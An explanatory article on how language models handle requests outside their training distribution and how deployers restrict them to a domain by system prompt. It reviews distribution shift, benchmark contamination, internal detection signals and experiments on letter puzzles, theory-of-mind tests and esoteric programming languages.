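# Out-of-distribution reliability of large language models and prompt-based domain restriction

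## How language models are trained, instructed and given a domain

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns it has learned from a very large body of writing. Organisations build assistants on such models, and people send these assistants requests that nobody planned for. Some requests are *out of distribution*, which means they are unlike anything in the model's training, so the model may answer them badly. Others are *out of scope*, which means they fall outside the job that the deployer (the organisation that puts the model to work) has in mind, and the deployer wants the model to decline them however well it could answer. A request can be one without being the other.

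For example, a hospital might put an assistant on its website to book, move and cancel appointments. It rents access to a developer's model and writes instructions for it rather than training its own, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field. The developer trained the model without knowing anything about the hospital, which has little idea what the model learned.

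### Training

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "Your appointment is on", the token "Monday" has a fairly high probability and "giraffe" has almost none. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this produces the whole reply, and the reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it.

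Developers train a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed it billions or trillions of examples, and the model predicts each next token. Whenever it gives a low probability to the token that follows, the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. The procedure lowers the sum of −log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) over all the tokens in the data. A phrase contributes to that sum every time it occurs, which is the basic reason why frequency in training matters. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but often poor at following instructions. Given a question, it may respond with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

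Post-training turns the base model into something a hospital could use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several methods. Developers train the model further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning), reward outputs that people prefer, or reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. The model learns to follow instructions, to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and to refuse some requests. Post-training and extra computation at the time of use account for a larger share of recent progress than they did when developers mainly made models larger.

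A model's *training distribution* is the mix of texts and tasks from both stages, including their relative frequencies. Its boundaries are hard to determine, partly because most developers disclose little about their data. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no training process can cover every situation, because real use includes many rare cases that only appear at scale.

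### Instructions, context and agents

After training, deployers influence a model mainly through text. The model's context is everything it can read while writing a reply: the deployer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results the software has added. Anthropic compares the context window, the space available for this text, to a "working memory", separate from the training data. The context can greatly change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning when the change comes from material in the prompt.

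The deployer's standing instructions go into the *system prompt*, which comes before the user's messages. Anthropic's *system prompts* page shows that the prompt for its own chat app gives the model the current date, which it could not otherwise know, at the start of every conversation. The hospital's system prompt would name the assistant's job, list what it may and may not help with, and supply a stock reply for everything else. Providers use different names for the system prompt, as Real Python's *system prompt* entry notes. OpenAI calls it the developer message in its chat interface, while Anthropic and Google have settings named "system" and "system_instruction".

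A system prompt is text, and models follow it because developers train them to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that determines its authority. OpenAI's rules come first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. Text from a tool or inside a quotation has no authority by default. OpenAI revised the document on August 18, 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* list no change to this ranking.

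Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out a similar order, though not a strict one, since users keep some entitlements that a deployer cannot remove. Under it, deployers may stop the model from producing content unrelated to their core use case, and the model should follow odd-looking restrictions as a new employee would. If an airline's system prompt forbids talk of the current weather, for example, the model should assume there is a sensible reason, such as to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice about delays, and tell the customer that it can't discuss the weather. Both documents describe what the companies intend, and how well models obey their system prompts in practice has to be tested separately.

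A system prompt does not remove any of a model's abilities. The hospital's instructions may lead the model to decline to write Python, but if it could write Python before, that ability remains in its weights.

To let the assistant book appointments, the hospital also connects the model to its calendar. This makes it an *agent*, a language model that acts over many steps with tools. In the scheme OpenAI describes, the deployer lists the available tools and how to call them. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, and the software runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation. The model then runs again, and the cycle repeats until it produces a message that ends its turn. To move an appointment, the assistant might look up the patient's booking, search for free slots, reserve one and cancel the old one. Each result enters the context, so an agent can encounter unfamiliar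 material mid-task even when the patient's request was ordinary. Some steps are also hard to undo. If the assistant cancels the old slot before it has secured a new one, another patient may take the old slot.

### Distributions and how they shift

A distribution describes how often each kind of thing occurs. If 60 of every 100 messages to the hospital ask for a new appointment, 25 ask to move one and 15 ask to cancel, those shares are a distribution over kinds of request. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a developer trained or tested a model on and the data the model receives in use.

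Shifts are usually classified using pairs of an input x and a right answer y. The probability of a pair can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), where the bar means "given". Here p is the distribution in training, and q is the distribution in use. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) presents each kind of shift as the replacement of one factor.

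Statisticians call it covariate shift when the distribution of inputs changes from p(x) to q(x) but the right answer to any given input stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it doesn't look much like the training pictures.

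In label shift, the frequency of the answers changes instead, from p(y) to q(y), while p(x | y) stays fixed. Illness is the standard example, because diseases cause symptoms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a virus makes 80% of infected people cough and that 10% of uninfected people also cough. If 1% of people have the virus, the probability that a person with a cough is infected is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.099), or about 7%. If a pandemic raises the infected share to 20%, that probability rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. The virus causes coughs as often as before, but a diagnostic program with the old 1% rate built in will still put the probability at about 7%.

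Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer, from p(y | x) to q(y | x). *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States, so the right word for the same drink depends on the region. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example closer to language models. A model whose training ended before 2023 may answer that Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, when the right answer to the same question has become Inter Miami.

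These categories are harder to separate than the formulas suggest. In the cough example, p(y | x) also changed, from 7% to 67%. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines concept shift broadly as any change in that term, so the pandemic would count. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also uses a pandemic cough to illustrate label shift, but defines label shift as a change in the answers while the inputs keep their distribution. That definition does not fit the textbook example, in which the share of people who cough rises from about 11% to 24%. A single event can also cause several shifts at once. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that after 2020 doctors might label certain chest X-ray patterns as COVID-19 pneumonia that they had once labelled bacterial pneumonia, which is concept shift.

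Text also makes the scheme harder to apply, because a message rarely has just one right reply. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) models the answer as a draw from a range of possible answers to the same input, whereas much earlier theory assumed a single fixed answer.

The classification is still useful because it shows which shifts a deployer can hope to notice and repair. All three could affect the appointment assistant. The inputs would shift if patients started dictating their messages and some words came out garbled. The frequency of answers would shift if vaccination grew from a tenth of all bookings to half in flu season. The relation between inputs and answers would shift if the cardiology clinic moved to another building, making the old directions wrong. Software that monitors incoming messages could detect the garbled words and perhaps the rise in vaccination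 bookings. It could not detect the clinic's move, because patients would still ask for directions in the same words. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which every cat is suddenly labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", a change that the pictures alone would not reveal. Once someone at the hospital notices that the directions are wrong, the repair is easy because the new address fits in the system prompt.

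Inputs that never occurred in training are harder to handle. A standard correction for covariate shift weights each training example by q(x) / p(x), so that examples more common in use than in training count for more. Where p(x) is zero, the ratio is infinite and there is no training example to weight. The model then has to extend what it learned from other inputs, or someone has to supply the missing information.

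### Familiarity and permission

The hospital's engineers invented the query language for its booking database and never published it, so no developer can have trained a model on it. Four requests to the assistant show how familiarity and permission combine.

| | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | "Can I move my Tuesday appointment to Thursday?" | "Write me a Python script that sorts a list of names." |
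| **Unfamiliar** | "Book the next free cardiology slot", where the assistant must write the booking in the hospital's private query language | "Write me that script in Befunge", a programming language that very few people use |

How familiar a request is to a model is a matter of degree and depends on the model, while whether the request is permitted depends on the deployment. The deployer can change what is permitted by editing a few lines of instructions. The Python request would be in scope at a software company that rents the same model.

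The model needs to handle the two allowed requests competently. The hospital can expect it to manage the Tuesday appointment, but has to find out whether it can use the private query language. If the model is likely to get the query wrong, it should hand the patient over to a booking clerk. Declining because the answer would probably be wrong is called abstention. The model should refuse the two forbidden requests, however well it could answer them. It fails the hospital if it attempts either one, whether it produces nonsense for the Befunge script or writes flawless Python.

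A remedy for one problem therefore need not help with the other, and it can do harm. If the hospital pastes the manual for its query language into the system prompt, bookings may improve, but the model gains no new reason to refuse Python requests. If the hospital adds a blunt rule against writing code, the model may stop answering Python requests, but it may also refuse to write the private query language, which looks much like code. A filter that blocks unfamiliar inputs would do worst here, because it would allow Python requests, which are very familiar to a language model, and block the one unusual task the hospital needs done.

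Research papers abbreviate both "out of distribution" and "out of domain" as OOD, which makes the two problems easy to confuse. Tamang and colleagues use the abbreviation for unfamiliar data, such as a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background when the training pictures showed dogs on grass. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) use it in *OffTopicEval* for forbidden requests. They set up 21 assistants by system prompt, including one named "medischeduler" that is evidently similar to the hospital's, and check whether each declines questions outside its job. They call these assistants agents, although the assistants are defined by rules about which questions to answer, not by tool use. Many of the off-topic questions come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as mathematics. Such questions are thoroughly familiar to language models, so a question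 labelled OOD in *OffTopicEval* could easily be in distribution in Tamang and colleagues' sense.

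## What counts as outside the training distribution

A request is out of distribution when it was absent from a model's training data or very rare in it. Applying this definition requires deciding which training examples count as the same request and how rare a request must be to qualify. Some researchers search the training data for the request. Others consider how probable the request is under the model, whether it combines familiar parts in a new way, or how far a whole set of requests is from the training data. These definitions can classify the same request differently. A deployer can rarely apply any of them to a closed model, whose developer keeps its data and weights private.

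### Absence from the training data

According to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), detecting unfamiliar inputs traditionally meant finding inputs that were not in the training data, but training on web-scale text has blurred that boundary. A definition based on exact wording would also be too broad, because even an ordinary request such as "Can I move my 3.40 with Dr Okafor to the Thursday after Easter?" may never have been typed before. A useful definition needs a rule for when two different texts pose the same task.

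Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the item is enough to solve the question. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for basic Python, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The published training data of the language model Olmo 3 contains a function that does the same thing with different names, comments and steps. The two texts share few long strings of characters, but a model that learned from one could solve the other.

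This rule is closer to what a deployer needs to know. The deployer still has to judge what "is enough" means, and the answer depends partly on the model, since a strong model can generalize further from the same example than a weak one.

### Low probability under the model

A language model gives every text a probability, so a text might count as out of distribution when that probability is low. Probability does affect performance. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that, because models learn by guessing the next token, they would do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, and worse when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4, now an old model, decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when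 it was an unlikely string of words, although the decoding rule was the same.

Low probability does not reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. In 2018 researchers found that image models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) links this to simplicity, because simple images get high probabilities whatever they show. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) describes a similar failure with DNA, where the probability depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C. Probability ranked a random pair of sequences, one familiar and one foreign, in the right order only 62.6% of the time (an AUC of 0.626), compared with 50% for guessing.

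Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose that a familiar input should have a *typical* probability, so one that is too high is as suspicious as one that is too low. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely single result of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that happens only about once in 38,000 series. A typical series has around ten tails. In text, a page that repeats one word is like the series of 100 heads, because each repetition soon becomes easy to predict.

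Language models add two complications. Post-training rewards the outputs people prefer, so a model's probabilities no longer simply reflect how common a text was in its training data. Many methods also need access to those probabilities, which restricts them to open models. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes this limitation for one method of dating a model's knowledge.

### New combinations of familiar parts

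Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, classify a test task by whether its operations, and the sequence they form, appeared in training. The tasks apply operations to short strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Another moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. A test sequence can be one the model saw in training, a new sequence of operations it saw, a mixture of seen and unseen operations, or made up entirely of unseen operations.

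The scheme is exact because the researchers chose the parts, but a combination classed as new may not require the model to do anything new. For example, the two operations give the same result in either order (APPL becomes CCYN both ways), and applying the 13-place shift twice returns the original string. Ordinary language also has no predefined list of parts. If the parts are words, nearly every sentence is a new combination. If they are skills, someone has to decide whether writing a booking in the hospital's private query language combines two familiar skills, booking and database querying, or requires a third that the model never learned.

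### Distance between distributions

Tamang and colleagues call a whole test data set out of distribution when its joint distribution of inputs and answers differs in any way from that of the training data. Almost every deployment would meet this definition, so the size of the difference is the useful measure.

*Total variation distance* measures how much two distributions P and Q differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, which equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all outcomes x. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a hospital's messages changed from 60% new bookings, 25% rescheduling requests and 15% cancellations to 40%, 30% and 30%, the distance would be half of 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15, or 0.20.

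Zhao and colleagues use this distance to limit how badly a model can do after a shift. A loss scores each answer from 0 (perfect) to B (worst), and risk is the average loss. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, they state,

test risk ≤ training risk + 2B × distance + B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

If B = 1, the training risk is 0.02, n = 10,000 and the confidence level is 95% (δ = 0.05), the last term is about 0.012. At a distance of 0.05, the limit is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.012, or about 0.13. At a distance of 0.6, it is about 1.23, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

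The proof splits the gap between test risk and training risk into a part due to the shift and a part due to luck in the training sample. The distance limits the first part, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits the second. Both steps have a flaw. For the shift, Zhao and colleagues use a rule for quantities between −B and B, which produces the factor 2B. Losses lie between 0 and B, so a factor of B is enough, and the two limits fall to about 0.08 and 0.63.

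The flaw in the sampling step is more serious. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model chosen before the sample is drawn, but training fits the model to that sample. Suppose a model memorised its 10,000 examples and answered everything else wrongly. Its training risk would be 0, and with no shift the formula would put its test risk at 0.012 or less, although it would fail on nearly every new request. The formula holds if the 0.02 is measured on 10,000 fresh examples that the model never trained on.

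Even a correct upper bound does not show that a model must fail. If every patient wanted to cancel, the distance from the original mix would be 0.85, yet the assistant might do better than before because cancelling is easy. Zhao and colleagues call the bound a theoretical foundation for their view that written-out reasoning works only near the training data. The bound fits that view, but it would also hold for a model that handles any shift. They also derive an exponential fall in success as novelty grows, but this follows from their assumption that each new part multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one.

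Total variation is also a poor measure of how much a body of text has changed. If a software update stamped every message with a code that never occurred in training, the distance would rise to 1 even if the patients' requests stayed the same. This is because the probability that a message contains the code would go from 0 to 1.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, argues that the distribution for a language model includes the user's goals, the form of the interaction and the scoring rule as well as the inputs. On this view, a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data, then fail when the goal or the form of the interaction changes. The distribution may also shift as users adapt their prompts to the model's replies.

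### How test questions leak into training

All four definitions are hard to apply to a closed model, because nobody outside the developer can inspect its training data. Even open data is hard to search. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, retrieved the training items closest to each test question, and used another language model to check whether they were duplicates.

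Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate in Olmo's training data, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the post-training data, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed. These figures are probably too low, because the judging model missed some duplicates and the search did not cover most of the pretraining data.

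Test questions get into training data because people publish them, discuss them and write similar ones, and developers collect the results. Developers filter for test questions, but the usual filters look for matching strings, such as 50 identical characters or 13 identical words in a row. No single filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates they found. Leakage can also happen without any question entering the training data. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) point out in *MathArena* that developers may use benchmark scores to choose training settings or model versions.

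To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples, with and without semantic duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Each of those questions had four duplicates, matching the rate they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo's data. The models trained with duplicates scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half of the test than those trained without them. For Olmo, part of that gap arose because the model without duplicates got worse during training. Olmo's scores on a related test stayed flat, but they were near chance, so this is only weak evidence that the gains were narrow.

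"Contamination" seems too strong a word for some of this. Flattening a list is ordinary Python, so any model trained on real Python code will have had examples of it in its training data. The finding still shows that a benchmark can be new to its authors and consist almost entirely of in-distribution tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers may now aim to include all common tasks in training, which would make performance outside it matter less. They reply that filling in between known examples, even very well, may not be equivalent to handling new ones.

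### Stand-ins for the missing data

When researchers can't inspect a model's training data, the cleanest alternative is to train a new model on data they made themselves. Zhao and colleagues do this with their letter puzzles, in a set-up called DataAlchemy, so they know exactly what each model saw. The set-up is less realistic, however, because these models never read ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two web-trained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on puzzles they had previously answered at random. Random answers show that a model cannot do a task, but not that its training data contained nothing like it. In fact, the 13-place shift is a well-known cipher, ROT13, that is easy to find online.

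Another substitute is to count public examples. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on obscure programming languages and measures each language's rarity by the number of projects tagged with it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Python had 684,596 projects, Brainfuck had 2,028, and Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays, had 11. Tags undercount the code that exists, and the ratios between languages hold only if the undercount is uniform, as Sharma and Chopra assume. The counts are also weak evidence about post-training, where a developer could generate any number of Brainfuck programs and check them automatically. Sharma and Chopra consider this unlikely because the languages have almost no commercial value. The languages are also hard by design, so a low score could reflect difficulty as well as rarity.

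Testing a model on events after its training cutoff, the date at which its data supposedly ends, avoids some of these problems, but that date is unreliable. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting test, treats it as only a coarse proxy for what a model knows, and *LLMLagBench* finds that models often have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date and that a system prompt can supply later facts. Using the release date is safer because the weights normally stay fixed from then on.

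Balunovic and colleagues tested models on mathematics competitions held after the models came out. They found strong signs of contamination in an older competition, AIME 2024. A new problem can still belong to a familiar type, though competition organisers screen for originality. Once a competition's problems are online, later models can train on them, so the competition is no longer new.

Researchers often take a drop in scores after a model's training cutoff as a sign that earlier questions leaked into its training data. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this drop depends on the wording of the questions. On multi-step problems that a language model wrote from dated mathematics and physics papers, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher when the papers came from after the models' cutoffs. On fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers' abstracts,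 three models dropped by 0.7 to 2.3 points, and an existing set of papers gave drops of 3.5 to 5.3 points in three others. The absence of a drop therefore doesn't show that the source material was absent from training.

Researchers sometimes alter known problems by rewording them or changing their numbers. This can stop a model from recalling the original text but, as Balunovic and colleagues note, it doesn't make the method unfamiliar, because the altered problem requires the same reasoning. The changes may also make the problem harder, in which case a lower score is weak evidence of memorisation.

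### Signals inside the network

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) look for signs of unfamiliar text in the model's internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild this activity from a small number of active features. If x is the list of numbers one layer produces for a token, the autoencoder computes feature strengths z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and rebuilds x as Dz. Its training minimises ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which penalises both rebuilding errors and active features. Activity from unfamiliar text should need more active features, produce larger rebuilding errors, or both.

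An "energy score" combines the two signs by adding two terms. The first is the reconstruction error divided by its median on the training data. The second is the sum of zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ), where zᵢ is how strongly feature i responds and pᵢ is the fraction of the training data on which it was active. A rare feature that responds strongly therefore raises the score most.

Suresh and colleagues trained a model with 25 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a word split into tokens. When every word contained a typo, the model's activity involved nearly 30% more features. The average energy score was 527.9 on clean text, 568.7 when half the words had typos, and 600.4 on Shakespeare. The score separated clean from misspelled text with an AUC of 0.815 when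 20% of words had typos and 0.999 when 80% did.

Suresh and colleagues then tested Llama 3.1 8B, a web-trained model. Its average energy score rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of words had typos, but the scores of clean and misspelled texts overlapped more than in the small model, probably because Llama's training data contained many typos. On MMLU, typos in just 5% of the words in the questions cut Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% and that of GPT-4o mini, a closed model, from 82.1% to 74.9%. The researchers could not compute an energy score for GPT-4o mini because the method needs access to the model's internals.

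The Llama result is harder to interpret than the small-model one. Llama's autoencoder was trained on chat conversations, so a high score means that a text is unlike those chats, not necessarily that it is unlike Llama's pretraining data. Typos also change how words split into tokens, and that alone could activate extra features.

In the small model, the energy score was compared with two older measures. Entropy reflects the model's uncertainty about the next token, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far internal activity lies from its usual range. With typos in 20% of words, the energy score's correlations with both were below 0.09 in absolute value. With typos in 80% of words, they rose to 0.43 and 0.66. The measures therefore agree better on obvious cases than on mild ones, where a deployer would most need help.

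### Four hard cases

A text full of typos is out of distribution for the TinyStories model by any of the definitions. For a web-trained model, whether it is out of distribution depends on the level of description, because a particular misspelling may be new while misspelling in general is common. Both models will assign the text a low probability, which reflects unpredictability as much as unfamiliarity, since even a model trained on millions of typos cannot predict which one comes next.

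Suppose someone translates a well-known exam question into a language with very little text online. The translated wording is improbable and absent from the training data, and the combination of question and language is new. But the English original may have appeared in the data many times. By Spiesberger and colleagues' rule, the original is a semantic duplicate of the translation if learning the original is enough to answer the translation. That depends on how well the model connects the two languages, which an outsider can find out only by testing the model.

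Brainfuck is rare in training data, but some of its programs are more familiar than others. The "Hello World" program appears in many tutorials, while a program that finds the longest rising sequence in a list may not appear anywhere. Probability could be a misleading measure of familiarity here, as it was with simple images, because the language has only eight single-character commands. The next character is often easy to guess even when the program as a whole is unfamiliar.

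AI systems now produce new proofs for open problems by combining known lemmas. The whole proof is absent from the training data, but each step may be familiar and even probable given the steps before it. If novelty is defined by combinations, the proof is outside the distribution, but so is a routine homework proof that uses its lemmas in a new order. None of the definitions measures how hard it was to find the right combination.

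## How performance changes on unfamiliar tasks

Language models' performance on tasks absent from their training ranges from complete failure to near-perfect. Small models trained on a few letter puzzles fail when the puzzle changes slightly. The commercial model GPT-5.4 solved at most 6% of a set of problems in the programming language Brainfuck in one 2026 study, and 99% of them in another, where it could run its own code and keep files. Outsiders can rarely establish what a model was trained on, but they can easily vary what it is allowed to do during a test, which can change its score greatly.

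### Letter puzzles with known training data

Zhao and colleagues made all the training data for DataAlchemy themselves. Each query contains a string of letters and a sequence of operations. The model writes out the string after each operation and ends with the answer. The main experiments use two operations, called R and M here. R shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and M moves the first letter to the end. R turns APPLE into NCCYR, and M turns it into PPLEA. For "M, then M again", the model should write PPLEA and then PLEAP.

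The researchers trained models on some pairs of operations and tested them on others:

| Test condition | Example pairs in training | Example pair in the test | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen pair | R–R | R–R | 100% |
| New pair of seen operations | R–R, R–M, M–R | M–M | 0.01% |
| One unseen operation | R–R | R–M | 0% |
| Only unseen operations | R–R | M–M | 0% |

A reply counts as an exact match only if both the working and the answer are right. Wrong replies still partly resembled the correct ones. Zhao and colleagues also measured edit distance, the amount of change needed to turn a reply into the correct one, on a scale where 0 is perfect. It averaged 0.13 for the new pair and 0.30 when both operations were unseen.

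On the new pair, the models wrote the intermediate string correctly every time but almost always got the answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to models falling back on the most similar pair from their training. Given APPLE and "M, then M", a model that followed the familiar pair M–R would correctly write PPLEA, but then write CCYRN instead of PLEAP. Models trained only on R–M and tested on M–R always got the answer right but the working wrong. For APPLE, they evidently wrote NCCYR instead of PPLEA and still reached CCYRN, because these two operations give the same result in either order.

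The two zeros in the table are less informative than they look. A model trained only on R cannot work out what M does, because the query names the operation without explaining it. A person in the same position would also score zero. R also undoes itself, so a model trained only on R–R saw only puzzles whose answer was the original string. The 0.01% is stronger evidence because the models had been trained on both operations. But they had seen only three pairs, so their training did little to teach them to treat each operation as a separate step that could appear in any position.

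Zhao and colleagues repaired the failure by mixing examples of the unseen task into further training. A share of about 0.015% was enough for the model to learn the task quickly. In a data set of all 456,976 four-letter strings, that would be about 69 examples. This is encouraging for a deployer who can fine-tune a model, provided someone has noticed which task is missing.

Changes in length also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters so that their working had the usual length. Changing the number of operations had a similar effect. Training on more one-step puzzles improved performance on those puzzles but reduced it on two-step puzzles, and a model trained on only one type failed at the other. A hospital could see similar failures if it fine-tuned a model on single-patient bookings and a parent then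 asked for appointments for three children.

In the last set of tests, the researchers disturbed the format of the query by inserting, deleting or replacing a token. Insertions lowered scores the most. Disturbing the letters or the names of the operations lowered scores much more than disturbing the other tokens, but some of this drop comes from lost information. If a random symbol replaces a letter of APPLE, the query no longer contains the information needed for the original answer, so even a perfect solver would lose points.

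The pattern held for models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights, and for both of the standard designs the researchers used. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, the web-trained models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on the puzzles, showed similar trends. All these experiments test what a model learns from narrow training and can then apply without further help. The models were given no explanation of the rules and no way to check their work, whereas a deployed assistant often has both.

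### Altered versions of familiar problems

To test web-trained models, researchers have more often altered familiar problems and measured the drop in scores. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) did this with school mathematics problems, and Zhao and colleagues cite it as evidence that changes irrelevant to the solution, such as a distracting phrase, can lower performance substantially. Studies of "counterfactual" tasks instead changed a convention, for example by asking for sums in base 9 rather than base 10. Sharma and Chopra mention two more results from 2024. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, a newly written counterpart of a popular mathematics benchmark, and reordering the answer options lowered accuracy on MMLU's exam questions by up to 13%. These models are now several generations old, so the sizes of the drops are mainly of historical interest.

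An experiment can also change the training and keep the tests fixed. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) asked whether a model that improves on one set of problems has learned the underlying skill, in this case theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look for it. Answering correctly requires separating what Sally believes from where the marble is.

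Sarangi and Salam used reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the model. A right answer earned 1 point, and using the required format earned 0.1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with 7 billion weights, on every combination of three data sets, producing seven trained models. HiToM contains stories generated from templates, FANToM contains conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM contains stories designed to be difficult for models. They used a fourth set, OpenToM, only for testing. The scores below are percentages. Like the trained models, the untrained model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

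| Test | Untrained model | Models trained on this set | Models trained only on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | 27.0 | 91.0–93.0 | 14.5–24.0 |
| HiToM | 44.4 | 71.7–82.9 | 37.1–42.5 |
| ExploreToM | 57.5 | 79.0–85.1 | 54.4–59.5 |
| OpenToM | 59.2 | – | 56.9–61.8 |

Every trained model improved greatly on the sets it was trained on, but none clearly improved on other sets, and most got slightly worse on them. The OpenToM test had 600 questions, so chance alone could move a score by about four points either way, and a small gain might have gone undetected. The FANToM questions used for training had two possible answers, so the untrained model's score of 27% was well below what guessing would give. It seems to have made a consistent error, and learning to reverse that error could account for much of the large gain on FANToM.

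The improvement did not even carry over to a different form of question about the same conversations. When the model had to list all the characters who knew a fact, the untrained version scored 43.0% and the trained versions scored between 40.9% and 45.9%.

Even when a model improves on an unfamiliar task, it may have learned a shortcut. Sarangi and Salam trained a small model on HiToM, which asks about beliefs up to four levels deep, as in "A thinks that B thinks that C thinks that D thinks", but left the fourth level out of training. The model's score on the fourth level rose from 34.2% to 94.2%, yet it scored only 73.3% on the first level, 77.5% on the second and 86.7% on the third. Because it did better as the questions became harder, Sarangi and Salam conclude that it had found a shortcut in the templates that works best on the deepest questions. Another test supports this conclusion: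 when they trained the model only on the fourth level, its score on the first dropped from 65.8% to 35.0%. However, they infer the shortcut from the scores and do not identify it. The study also covers only one small model with 900 training examples per set, and larger models may transfer more.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

Programming allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can keep the problem the same and change only the language. In EsoLang-Bench, published in March 2026, Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list. They tested five leading models on them in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages. Two of these are Befunge-98, whose programs are laid out on a grid and can run in several directions, and Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have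 meaning. A solution counted only if its output was exactly right in all six tests.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but scored between 0% and 11.2% in the esoteric languages. The prompt included each language's documentation, and three of the five prompting methods let the models revise a program up to five times after seeing the output of the interpreter (the software that runs it). Giving the models solved examples barely helped. The top score, 9 of 80 problems, came from GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98 with interpreter feedback. No model solved any problem in Whitespace with any method.

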